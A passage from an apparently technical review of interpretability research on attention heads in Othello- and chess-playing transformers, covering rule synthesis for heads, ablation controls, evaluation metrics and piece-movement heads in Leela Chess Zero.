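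The experiment is a good model for testing attention rules because it compares replacing neurons with trees to two ways of disabling the same neurons. But it covers only the neurons that the trees already described well, so its success doesn't show that trees could replace the others. The trees also received the true board as input, including which discs the last move had flipped, whereas a "mine" rule would have to work from the number of moves alone.

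For a mine-head, several replacement patterns would help to show which part of the rule matters:

| Replacement pattern | What a comparison with the mine rule tests |
|---|---|
| The head's average pattern in other games | Whether the short formula loses anything that a fixed table could keep |
| Equal weights on "my" moves | Whether the preference for recent moves matters |
| The same fall-off on "your" moves | Whether the choice of player matters |
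| Equal weights on all available moves | Whether the rule beats attending everywhere |

If $L$ is the network's average prediction loss, a single number can summarise the comparison with equal weights:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{equal}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{equal}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 1 means the rule works as well as the original pattern, and 0 means it does no better than equal weights. If $L_{\text{equal}}$ and $L_{\text{original}}$ are almost the same, the network doesn't depend on where this head attends, and the test can't distinguish a good rule from a bad one.

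When only one head is replaced by its rule, the many similar heads could easily compensate for the rule's errors. Replacing all the mine-heads and yours-heads together would be a harder test, since the remaining heads would have less chance to compensate. Errors from early layers would also affect the information that later heads copy, so a rule that looks almost perfect for each head separately could fail when applied to all of them.

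### Why legal-move accuracy can hide the damage

Checking whether the network's top-ranked move is still legal is an easily understood but insensitive way to score a replacement. Suppose ten moves are legal and the network gives each 10%. A bad replacement could cut one move to 0.5% and raise the other nine slightly, and the top-ranked move would still be legal. The single-layer, single-head model of Hazineh and colleagues plays legal moves about 95% of the time, so even 95% accuracy after a replacement would be a poor result.

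Singh and colleagues define accuracy more strictly. The network must rank all $K$ legal moves above every illegal one. In the example, it would still pass as long as each illegal move stayed below 0.5%. When they removed neurons that detect a particular reason why a move is legal, accuracy fell only from 0.99996 to 0.994, but the probability of the affected move dropped below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of cases. When the move was legal for a different reason, this happened in 9.4% of cases.

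The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all the probabilities before and after a change, would catch such losses. For original probabilities $p_i$ and new ones $q_i$, it is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the ten-move example, $D$ is about 0.21 (it would be 0 if the predictions were unchanged), although both accuracy measures are still perfect. A replacement test should report $D$ alongside legal-move accuracy and break both down by move number, because a rule that works in the opening may fail once a head has 50 moves to attend to.

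## Can the rules be found automatically?

Researchers have automated parts of this work, but nobody seems to have automatically searched for attention rules in a model trained on a game. Hayes and colleagues had one language model write programs for the attention heads of others. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules directly from the weights of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Singh and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, but their rules describe MLP neurons and don't cover where any head attends.

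### Programs written by a language model

In the method of Hayes and colleagues, each candidate rule is a Python function that takes a text and returns a complete attention table. It has no access to the network's activations. The search for one head's program has five steps:

1. Record the head's attention tables on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them, with the tokens they connect, in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
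3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 to write a function that reproduces the tables. The function may call NumPy for calculations and two standard libraries for analysing language.
4. Score the function, show the language model the stories where it did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep the original or the revision, whichever does better on stories held back for validation.

The score in steps 4 and 5 compares both tables with their average $\bar{A} = (A+\hat{A})/2$:

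$$\text{JSD}(A,\hat{A}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(A\,\|\,\bar{A}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\hat{A}\,\|\,\bar{A})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using it to compare the tables directly would fail for most short rules, because it is infinite whenever the rule puts zero weight on a position where the head puts some. In the earlier example of a mine rule with an IoU of 0.87, the head put 5% of its weight on such a position, so the direct divergence is infinite. The averaged version is 0.019, on a scale from 0 to 0.69.

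The search covered 1,664 heads in four models and produced fewer than 4,000 candidate programs for about $150. Hayes and colleagues tested each head against all the programs written for its model and picked the one with the highest IoU, the overlap measure from the previous section. The best program for a head was often written for a different head. The last column converts each mean into the share of attention weight that would be misplaced for a head with exactly that score.

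| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of the best program | Weight in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 18% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 15% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 12% |

All three means are well above the scores for uniform attention and for attention to random tokens. The programs fit the fourth model, BERT, much less well. Hayes and colleagues suggest that BERT's attention is harder to predict because it can go to later words as well as earlier ones. If they are right, Othello-GPT should not have this problem, because its attention can't go to later moves.

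Scores vary widely around these means. A substantial fraction of heads have no program that scores above 40%, and at that level 43% of the weight is in the wrong place. The rise in the mean from GPT-2 to Llama-3B is also hard to interpret. Hayes and colleagues think heads in larger models may have narrower jobs, but Llama-3B also has a larger library than GPT-2, so there are more programs that could match each head. Library size can't be the full explanation, since TinyLlama has slightly more programs than Llama-3B but a lower mean. In their appendix, Hayes and colleagues describe Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's best matches as stronger, which makes the rise harder to explain.

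### Replacing a quarter of the heads

Hayes and colleagues next replaced heads' attention patterns with patterns generated by the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 16%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss per token rose by about 0.15. They tested the models on text from TinyStories, the same collection the programs were written from.

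The models did about as well as before on six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning when 30 to 40% of their heads were replaced. This is weaker evidence for the replacements than it seems, because a multiple-choice test is about as insensitive to changes in a model's output as checking whether Othello-GPT's top-ranked move is legal.

The comparison with cruder patterns is more convincing. Replacing 5% of TinyLlama's heads, about 35 of them, with a simple positional pattern raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Across all pairs of heads and programs, the rank correlation between a higher IoU and a smaller rise in perplexity was above 0.9 in every model, so IoU seems to be a good way to choose which replacements to try.

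But a replacement may be harmless either because the program captures a pattern that the network needs or because the network hardly needs the head at all. Some models improved slightly on the multiple-choice tests after a few replacements, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that this resembles pruning, in which removing useless parts of a network does no harm. They also found that many high-scoring programs are very simple, and that many of GPT-2's heads match a program that attends mainly to the first token.

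Heads of this kind are often called attention sinks. A head with nothing to contribute still has to attend to some token, and it can safely attend to the first one if the vector it copies from there has little effect. Forcing such a head to attend to other tokens could do a lot of damage, because it would add information that the later layers don't normally receive. The disastrous result of the positional pattern therefore doesn't prove that the original heads were doing useful work.

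Two controls separate these cases: zero ablation and a wrong-category replacement, which gives the head a program of a different type, such as a grammatical rule for a head that attends to the first token. The combination of results matters more than either alone:

| Head's own program | Wrong-category program | Output set to zero | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little damage | Little damage | Little damage | The network hardly uses the head |
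| Little damage | Much damage | Little damage | The head mostly stays out of the way, and the program keeps it there |
| Little damage | Much damage | Much damage | The program captures a pattern that the network needs |

### What this means for first-move heads

A first-move head in Othello-GPT could easily be an attention sink too. Hazineh and colleagues count about four such heads in their model, nearly all in the last two layers.

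Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its residual stream depends entirely on the opening move. Othello allows four opening moves, so this stream can take only four values at any given layer. A head that put all its weight on position 0 would therefore add the same vector, one of four fixed ones, at every position for the rest of the game. At most, that vector could indicate which opening move was played. The model already represents the opening square as filled well before the last two layers.

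A first-move program would get an IoU close to 1 for such a head, and replacing the head with the program would change almost nothing. Replacing the head's output with its average would probably change very little too. If so, the near-perfect replacement would confirm where the head attends but wouldn't help explain how the model plays.

A result from Hazineh and colleagues also supports this. When they altered the board recorded in the middle layers, the predicted moves changed, but the same kind of alteration in the last two layers had no effect. However, they altered the board record, not the heads themselves, and nobody has published an ablation of the first-move heads.

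A program can also agree closely with a head's attention pattern and still miss what the head does. Hayes and colleagues note that some heads in Llama-3B attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else. Suppose a model of the full-sized game has a head similar to the D5 head in the 6 by 6 Othello model. It attends to position 0 until someone fills its square at position 50, then to that move for the remaining nine positions. A program that always predicts attention to the first move would be right in 50 of the 59 rows and score an IoU of 0.74, about the mean for TinyLlama, but would miss the only event that the head responds to.

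### Rules from attention features

Friedman and colleagues aim to express each feature of a head's output as a rule about features of its input. For every head in GPT-2 small, they trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary that He and colleagues used for Othello, to split the head's output into 2,048 features. An existing dictionary splits the streams that the heads read into 24,576 features.

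Let $u$ be the direction that detects an output feature, and let $d_q$ and $d_k$ be the directions of input features at the query and key positions. Two numbers, both calculated from the weights, describe how the features interact:

$$a(q,k) = d_q W_Q W_K^\top d_k^\top, \qquad v(k) = d_k W_V u^\top$$

The attention score $a(q,k)$ measures how strongly the query feature makes the head attend to the key feature. The value score $v(k)$ measures how much the key feature activates the output feature once the head attends to it. Different combinations of these scores give three types of rule.

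| Rule | What the scores look like | Example from GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | $a$ and $v$ are both high for one pair | Active at "then" if "If" came earlier |
| Absence | Another key attracts more attention but has a negative $v$ | Active at "com" after "://", unless "twitter" also appears |
| Counting | Attention is spread over several tokens, so their number matters | More active when "games" has appeared several times |

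The "twitter" example shows how an absence rule works. The value score of "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" barely pushes the output feature down directly. But its attention score is higher than that of "://" (0.097 compared with 0.079), so it suppresses the feature by drawing attention away from "://".

The D5 head works the same way, with position 0 in place of "://" and the move on D5 in place of "twitter".

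Counting also requires some competition for attention. In an invented example, the first token has a score of 3, each occurrence of "games" has a score of 2, and all other tokens have negligible scores. "Games" then gets 27% of the attention if it occurs once, 42% if it occurs twice and 52% if it occurs three times. An output feature that becomes active above 50% would detect three or more occurrences.

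To find the rules, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They rank these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring on a few examples how much each pair affects the output feature. The final description is a list of skip-gram rules, which predicts that the output feature is active if at least one rule matches the text.

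They scored these predictions on 100 randomly chosen features per head. For each feature, half of the examples were the texts that activated it most, and the other half were random texts in which it was inactive. They scored only whether the feature was correctly predicted to be active, and reported precision (the share of predicted cases that are right), recall (the share of real cases found) and F1. The baseline F1 is 0.67, which a rule would get by always predicting "active", since the feature is active in half the examples.

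The test is also fairly easy, because a random sample will rarely include texts that resemble the positive examples but don't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up favours recall over precision. They found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. A hundred rules for one of a head's 2,048 features is still a much longer description than a mine rule, which covers the head's whole attention table with one adjustable number.

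Features in later layers were the hardest to describe with short rules, with lower F1 scores even though they needed more pairs. The input dictionary may be partly responsible, because a feature that doesn't correspond to a single idea can make a simple computation look complicated.

Absence rules caused problems from the first layer on. The paper estimates in one place that they affect over a quarter of that layer's features and in another that they affect over a third, and the share grows in later layers. Friedman and colleagues tested these rules by adding the distracting word to the start of a text up to four times, and the output feature weakened with each copy. Someone reading only the texts that activate a feature would probably miss such a rule, because the distracting word is absent from them.

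Friedman and colleagues describe a problem with the method that would affect mine-heads. The method assumes that the input features that matter for a head's output also determine where it attends. Mine-heads don't fit this assumption because they select moves by their position in the sequence but copy information about squares. Starting from the value scores, the method would probably produce up to 60 separate rules, one per square, none of which would refer to whose move it was.

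The decomposition by He and colleagues avoids this problem because it starts from the attention score, but they didn't turn the result into a rule that predicts whole tables.

### Decision trees for Othello-GPT's neurons

The neuron study by Singh and colleagues is the only one of the three that used a game model, the 8-layer Othello-GPT. Their decision trees predict each neuron's activity from 320 yes-or-no facts about the board. For each square, three facts record whether it is mine, yours or empty, one records whether the latest move filled it, and one records whether that move flipped its disc. They trained the trees on 6,000 games and limited each tree to four questions in a row, so it has at most 16 possible outcomes.

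Turning a tree into a readable rule takes three steps. First, a threshold divides the tree's outcomes into high and low activity. Each route to a high outcome then becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and the routes are joined by "or". Finally, a simplification step merges awkward conditions, so "E2 is not yours" and "E2 is not empty" become "E2 is mine".

The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 neurons in layer 5, about 45% of the layer. Linear models restricted to a few facts did worse, as did an older algorithm that learns rules directly. The limit of four questions excludes some neurons that may well follow rules, such as those that need five conditions at once.

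Singh and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which they removed the neurons for one reason a move is legal, also tests these rules. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs along a diagonal and one along a row or column, then removed the neurons whose rules matched one of the two patterns. If the rules are right, this should lower the move's probability much more in positions where only that pattern makes the move legal than in positions where only the other pattern does. The table shows how often the probability fell below a given fraction of its original value, for 48 of the 60 squares.

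| Fraction of original probability | Pattern matching the removed neurons | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is clearly specific, occurring 4 to 10 times as often as it does for the other pattern. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after its supposed detectors were removed, so other parts of the network must also recognise these patterns. The table shows only the method's stronger results, because it omits the 12 squares next to the centre, which Singh and colleagues excluded after seeing weaker results there.

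None of this tests an attention rule. The trees take the board position as input, so they skip the step in which the heads combine the moves. A neuron's rule could therefore be perfectly accurate even if every published description of the heads were wrong.

### The choice of facts

Zhang (2026) later used similar trees on a different model in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Zhang trained a 6-layer transformer on 6 by 6 Othello and replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few features are active at a time. The trees could use up to ten questions, based on about 700 available facts that included the last six moves and the number of legal replies. The table shows the share of transcoder features that a tree predicted with a given F1.

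| Layer (counted from 0) | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 85% |
| 1 | 17% | 76% |
| 2 | 10% | 68% |
| 3 | 5% | 49% |
| 4 | 4% | 58% |
| 5 | 2% | 71% |

Zhang concludes that features become harder to interpret with depth. The results at the stricter threshold support this, but at the looser one the last layer does better than the three before it. Many of those late features need deep trees that people can't easily read, so a high F1 doesn't guarantee a short rule. Singh and colleagues found their best rules in layers 5 and 6 of the larger model. These results don't conflict, because the models, units and scores all differ.

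Many rules in layer 0 concern the move list directly. For example, one feature is active until someone plays either of two particular squares. Such a feature depends on attention because it uses information from earlier moves, but its rule doesn't show which head supplied it.

Zhang also compared single trees with random forests, which combine many trees and can express more complicated rules. A single tree was enough for over 70% of the features. For another 13 to 20%, even a forest did badly, which suggests that the list of facts lacked the right concept. A program for an attention head could fail for the same reason, and asking for more programs won't help much if the right concept is missing from the inputs and difficult to compute from them.

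### Running program synthesis on Othello-GPT

Othello makes it easy to supply good inputs. A short simulator can calculate the board after every move, the discs each move flipped and the legal replies. All this follows from the move list, so a program that uses it still counts as a rule. The programs for language models had to rely on general tools for analysing grammar and had no exact record of what the text describes.

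With the board as an extra input, the mine rule would be a program like this:

```python
def mine(moves, boards, r=0.5):
    T = len(moves)
    A = np.zeros((T, T))
    A[0, 0] = 1
    for t in range(1, T):
        for d in range(1, t + 1, 2):
            A[t, t - d] = r ** ((d - 1) / 2)
        A[t] /= A[t].sum()
    return A
```

This version ignores the boards. A competing program could use them to give less weight to a disc that the opponent has since flipped. If that program predicted a head's attention better in new games, that would be evidence that the head's attention depends on the board, which no fixed table can represent. The library could also include the other rules found by hand, with numbers such as $r$ fitted on a separate set of games.

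A program's inputs should depend on the layer of the head it describes. A head in layer 0 can use only the moves and their positions, so a layer-0 program that relies on flipped discs might fit well but couldn't describe how the head works. From layer 1 on, it would make sense to build one library of programs that can use the boards and one of programs that can't, and compare their scores. A program could also wrongly use later boards to fill in earlier rows. Rerunning it on a shortened game would reveal this, because the remaining rows should stay the same.

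The prompt would need a different selection of weights. In a full game, 2.5% of the 1,770 weights is 44, fewer than one per row. For a mine-head that weights all of "my" moves equally, the largest weights come from the start of the game, when few moves share the attention. The top 44 would all lie in the first 14 rows, and the language model would get no weights from the other 45. Choosing the largest few weights in each row would avoid this.

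Some heads may mix two rules, such as attending to all of "my" moves and giving extra weight to the opening. The code on *LLM Interpretability*, a project page about programs for attention heads, handles such cases by using linear regression to fit a weighted sum of several programs' tables. For Othello, the weights should be zero or positive and add up to 1. Ordinary regression doesn't guarantee this, and it can also add a constant to every cell, including those for moves that haven't happened yet.

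At the same cost per program, programs for all 64 heads would cost only about $6, but checking the results would take more effort. Replacing heads in order of IoU would probably start with the first-move and last-move heads, which put their weight on a single move. Hazineh and colleagues count about seven of these, so replacing a quarter of the heads (16) would have to include at least nine of other kinds. Every step should include the zero and wrong-category controls. For a mine-head, a natural wrong-category program is the yours rule with the same $r$, which keeps the preference for recent moves and changes only the player.

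## Do transformers trained on chess follow the same kinds of rule?

Transformers trained on chess partly follow the same kinds of rule, depending on their input. A move-reading chess model receives the game as a list of moves, as Othello-GPT does. In one such model, about a quarter of the heads attend to past moves in a regularly repeating pattern. A board-reading model receives the 64 squares of the current position. Many of its heads also follow short rules, but these describe how pieces move across the board.

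### Two tokens per move

In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied a model that reads chess moves, which Toshniwal and colleagues had trained on human games. It has the same design as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads (144 in total). It learned only to predict the next token, and it predicts legal moves with 97.7% accuracy.

An Othello move is a single square, but a chess move needs two, the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Each square is a separate token, so a pawn move from e2 to e4 becomes "e2" followed by "e4". The tokens therefore cycle through four roles: White's start square, White's end square, Black's start square, and Black's end square. Chess has no passes, so a token's position in the sequence determines its place in this cycle.

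In Othello, the distance back to an earlier token is enough to tell whose move it was. In this chess model, you also need to know whether the model is about to predict a start square or an end square. When it is about to predict a start square, the token two steps before the latest one is the end square of the same player's previous move. When it is about to predict an end square, that token is the opponent's start square.

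### The patterns in one opening

Davis and Sukthankar ran the model on the first 20 tokens (five moves by each player) of 1,000 games from the website Lichess. They averaged each head's attention table over all the games and named the patterns they saw in the resulting pictures.

This example shows what the names mean. White moves a pawn from e2 to e4, Black a pawn from e7 to e5, White a knight from g1 to f3, and Black a knight from b8 to c6. The model has read e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3, b8 and c6. White next moves a bishop from f1 to b5, so the model has to predict f1 and then b5. The last two columns show where a head that followed each pattern perfectly would attend.

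| Pattern | Rule | Before f1 | Before b5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Earlier squares of the kind that comes next (start or end) | e2, e7, g1, b8 | e4, e5, f3, c6 |
| Big checkers, own | Both squares of every move by the player to move | e2, e4, g1, f3 | e2, e4, g1, f3, f1 |
| Big checkers, opponent | Both squares of every move by the opponent | e7, e5, b8, c6 | e7, e5, b8, c6 |
| Columns | All end squares (or, in other heads, all start squares) | e4, e5, f3, c6 | e4, e5, f3, c6 |
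| Window pane | White's end squares before a White end square, otherwise everything about equally | All eight squares | e4, f3 |
| Waffle | The latest start square before an end square, all earlier end squares before a start square | e4, e5, f3, c6 | f1 |
| Backslash | The same player's previous square of the same kind | g1 | f3 |

The table is based on the assumption that the start square of an unfinished move already counts as part of that player's history. For the backslash pattern, Davis and Sukthankar describe heads that attend four tokens back, to the player's own start or end squares. This fits if the count starts from the token the model is about to predict, which puts the target three tokens before the latest one.

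The waffle pattern occurs in only one head, L3H5 (layers and heads in this model are numbered from 1). Its rule makes sense for chess, because the squares a piece can move to depend on where it starts. Two heads in layer 1, L1H5 and L1H12, have the backslash pattern. Many other heads mix several patterns, such as L4H12, which combines big checkers with backslash.

A single row of the attention table isn't enough to identify a pattern. In the row before b5, the checkers and columns patterns pick out the same four squares, and they differ only in the row before f1.

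### Othello's alternation at half speed

Big checkers heads are the chess counterpart of the mine-heads and yours-heads that Hazineh and colleagues found in Othello. In chess, each square of the chequerboard attention pattern is two tokens wide and two tokens high, because each player contributes two tokens in a row.

The checkers pattern looks more like Othello's. It puts weight on odd distances, so its table is the same as that of a mine-head that weights all moves equally. But in Othello, odd distances pick out one player's moves, while in this model they pick out both players' start squares or both players' end squares. The same table can stand for different rules, depending on how the researchers split moves into tokens.

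The score formulas show the difference. Let $p_j$ be $+1$ if token $j$ is a start square and $-1$ if it is an end square, and let $c_j$ be $+1$ for White's tokens and $-1$ for Black's. With a positive number $a$, these scores produce the two patterns:

$$s_{tj}^{\text{checkers}} = -a\,p_t\,p_j, \qquad s_{tj}^{\text{big checkers}} = a\,c_{t+1}\,c_j$$

The first formula is the same as the one for an Othello mine-head. In the second, the sign $c$ changes every two tokens $(+,+,-,-)$, and the query uses $c_{t+1}$ because the relevant player is the one who plays the next token. Replacing $a$ with $-a$ gives the version that attends to the opponent's moves.

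To produce a window pane, a head needs a query that affects the scores at only one of the four steps. Suppose the score is $a$ when the model is about to predict a White end square and the key is an earlier White end square, and 0 otherwise. Then all the scores are equal in three rows out of four, and the softmax spreads the weight evenly in those rows. This is the pattern that Davis and Sukthankar describe. The formulas show that a head could produce all these patterns from positions alone, but nobody has checked this model's QK circuits to see whether its heads do.

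The even-minus-odd score that finds mine-heads and yours-heads in Othello would miss big checkers heads. One player's tokens are at even and odd distances about equally often, so the score would be near zero. A score for this model would have to compare the four steps of the cycle.

### A quarter of the heads

Davis and Sukthankar counted the four most common patterns in every layer. They found 3 checkers heads, 20 big checkers heads, 7 columns heads and 7 window panes heads, for a total of 37 out of 144 heads.

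| Layer (counted from 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with one of the four patterns | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first seven layers contain 32 of the 37 heads. Layers 8, 11 and 12 have none. Othello-GPT's heads of this type, mine-heads and yours-heads, show a similar decline towards the end of the network, but they make up about 70% of its heads, compared with 14% for big checkers here.

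That gap may be smaller than it looks, because Davis and Sukthankar give no threshold for assigning a head to a pattern, and their count may leave out heads that combine patterns. Chess could also require fewer heads that attend to one player's moves. In Othello, every disc stays where it was placed, so a list of one player's moves shows which squares that player has filled. Chess pieces can move again, so the same list gives much less information about the board.

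Davis and Sukthankar also translated the state after each layer directly into a prediction, to see how early the final answer appears. By layer 9, the median cosine similarity to the final output is 92%. They take this, together with the concentration of regular heads in the early layers, as a sign that these heads help select the move. But the regular heads and the final answer could appear at similar depths without the heads helping to select the move. The study did not remove any heads or replace their patterns with a rule's, so its evidence remains at the weakest level of testing, which is looking at patterns.

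### What an average can hide

Averaging over 1,000 games keeps whatever is the same in every game and blurs everything else. For example, with ten tokens available, a head that always gives each token 10% of its attention has the same average as a head that puts all its attention on a single token, if that token is equally likely to be any of the ten.

The second kind of head could be very useful in chess. When f3 is a start square, the token doesn't show which piece is moving. A head could get that information by attending to the last move that ended on that square, such as the knight's move from g1. That move might be four tokens back in one game and forty in another, so an average table would show attention spread over many positions, even though the rule is simple enough to state in one sentence.

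Three heads in the last layer have smeared averages, and Davis and Sukthankar call them amorphous. They suggest these heads probably depend strongly on the state of the game. That is plausible, but heads that spread their attention evenly in every game would also have smeared averages. Comparing a few individual games with the average would distinguish the two cases.

The 20-token limit is another weakness, because a 40-move game has 160 tokens and the study covers only an eighth of it. Checkers heads seem to attend to the whole move history, but that history is at most 20 tokens here, and their attention might fade over longer distances.

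The limit also excludes promotions, in which a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The vocabulary has separate tokens for the new piece, and if a promotion adds one, every later token shifts one place in the cycle. A big checkers head would then mix up the players if it relied only on position, but not if it recognised White's and Black's tokens in some other way.

### Chess written one character at a time

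Changing the tokens again should change the patterns. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model with 50 million parameters on 5 million games in PGN, the usual text format for chess, in which a game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The model reads this text one character at a time. It learned to compute the state of the board and plays at a rating of about 1300, roughly the level of a casual club player. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, by Mei, proposes an algorithm that another model trained on PGN games might use to compute the board state.

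In PGN, the move e4 takes two characters and Nbxd2 takes five. The cycle of White's and Black's moves therefore has no fixed length, so a character's position in the text, or its distance from another character, doesn't show whose move it belongs to. A head that attends to one player's moves would need to use clues in the text. For example, White's move follows the full stop after the move number, while Black's follows a space. If such heads exist, their attention tables must change from game to game, even though the rule, "moves by the player about to move", is the same as in Othello.

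### When the board is the input

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a network in which each token represents a square and encodes which piece stands there. The version they used has 15 layers with 24 heads each, 360 in total, and about 109 million parameters. It has no causal mask, so every square can attend to every other square, and each head has a full 64 by 64 table of attention weights.

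Such a table has no entry for "my last move" because no token stands for a move. Leela normally also receives earlier boards, which contain some information about past moves. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to play from the current board alone, and it remained just as strong. This version receives no earlier boards, so a rule about past moves can't describe its heads.

Even with earlier boards as input, each token would still represent a square. The networks that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves receive the current board and the seven before it, and this history clearly improves their predictions. Each square's token contains that square's own history, so a head could attend to squares that have just changed, but there is no list of moves to attend to.

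Leela's input already contains the distinction between "mine" and "yours" that Othello-GPT has to compute. The input labels pieces as the player's own or the opponent's and turns the board to face the player about to move.

### Heads that follow a piece

In a board-reading network, the simplest rules depend on how two squares lie relative to each other. For a knight head, let $N(q)$ be the set of squares a knight's move away from the query square $q$. If the head treats them all alike, the weight it gives to a key square $k$ is

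$$A_{qk} = \frac{1}{|N(q)|} \ \text{ if } k \in N(q), \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

From f5, for example, a knight can reach eight squares, and each gets a weight of 0.125. From the corner a1 it can reach only b3 and c2, which get 0.5 each. The table is the same in every position, whether or not there is a knight on the board.

A fixed table like this can still produce useful information about a particular position. Suppose the only knight near f5 stands on d4. The head always attends from f5 to d4, but if its OV circuit copies only information about knights, it adds "a knight can reach this square" to the residual stream at f5. Without the knight, the attention would be the same, but the head would not add this information. Fixed attention can work the same way in Othello-GPT.

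Jenner and colleagues looked at attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, which together make up 22% of the network's attention heads. These heads are spread fairly evenly across all layers. The researchers found at most a few queen heads, and suspect that Leela handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads, since a queen can move like either piece.

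The network's input already contains some of this geometry. It includes a code for each square that lists all the squares some piece could reach from there in one move. The network still has to learn which of these moves belong to a knight and which to a bishop or rook. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a larger network that learns its own vectors for each pair of squares and found the same kind of heads, so the ready-made code seems unnecessary for such heads to form.

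Monroe and Chalmers say, without giving a count, that most heads in their models follow the movement of one piece, which is much more than 22%. They include king heads, which Jenner and colleagues left out, and the networks also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from how each group classified heads. As the formula above predicts, the patterns are fairly static and keep their specialisation even after the piece they follow has left the board, according to Monroe and Chalmers.

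### Testing the rules for pieces

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested written rules against a newer version of Leela. They first replaced each attention layer with a large set of small units, only a few of which are active on any square. Each unit has its own attention pattern but copies just one number. They then compared the squares where a unit was active with the squares that fit the rule. Precision is the share of the unit's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of the squares fitting the rule on which the unit was active.

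| Squares where the unit should be active | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the player's own king | 1 | 100% | 54.9% |
| A knight's move from the player's own knight | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Within reach of the player's own bishop | 7 | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Within reach of the player's own bishop | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Same colour as the square of the player's own king | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |

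High precision with low recall means that the rule is too broad. The unit in the last row, for example, is active only on squares of the right colour, but on fewer than one in eleven of them. The rule must be missing a condition that determines which ones. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network often splits one human concept into several finer ones.

These scores come from units that the researchers could interpret, so they don't show how well short rules would describe the rest. They also measure a combination of where a unit attends and what it copies. For example, the knight rule above would predict attention from each square to every square a knight's move away, while the rule in the table also requires a knight.

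Lin and colleagues tested such units in a position where White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Three units carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When they set these units' attention weights between the two squares to zero, the probability of the winning move fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. The effect is in the expected direction but small, perhaps because other units carry the same information.

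Jenner and colleagues ran a broader test on puzzles, which have only one winning move at the start and a known best line after it. The player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. If a knight makes the third move, the knight heads might compute what it could do from its new square. To test this, they zeroed the weights with which other squares attend to the square where the third move ends, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They kept the weight between the move's start and end squares so that the network could still evaluate the move itself.

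In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or with a random square, had little effect. The control using other pieces' heads is especially convincing because it always involves more heads than the main test. For a knight move, it covers 56 bishop and rook heads, compared with 22 knight heads.

The result shows that the choice of piece matters, as the labels predict. But the researchers only removed weights, so the result does not show that the simple formula could replace the heads' actual patterns. Some of these heads may vary their weights with the position, and that variation may matter.

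### Heads that depend on the position

The attention patterns of other heads depend on where the pieces are. In Monroe and Chalmers's largest model, head 3 in layer 1 always attends to the opponent's queen. Head 14 in layer 15 gives roughly equal weight to all the opponent's pieces. Head 2 in layer 11 attends to pieces that can move to the query square. Heads of this last kind occur in models of different sizes, but only in the second half of the layers. Monroe and Chalmers suggest that they rely on information about piece movement from earlier layers.

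These heads follow rules that a short program could compute from the board. Like the Othello head that attends to the move on D5, each head keeps the same rule while its attention table changes.

A head can also switch from one rule to another. In head L14H11 of the strongest network that Monroe and colleagues trained, the positional bias (the part of the score calculated from the whole board) covers a wide range of piece movements early in the game but mainly king moves late in the game, so a rule for this head would need to include the stage of the game. The bias is usually much more stable (see the correlations in the section on testing).

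The two parts of the score can jointly direct attention to a single square. In an example from the same paper, the query is White's rook on c1. The bias favours squares a rook's move away, while the query-key product favours important pieces. Adding them directs the attention to a black knight on c5 that is pinned, meaning it can't move without exposing a more valuable piece. Neither preference alone would describe this head's attention.

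The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues used has a similar component, called smolgen, which also reads the whole board. A head's query and key matrices therefore explain only part of its attention pattern. Analysing those matrices alone, as researchers have done for Othello heads, could miss whatever produces the rule.

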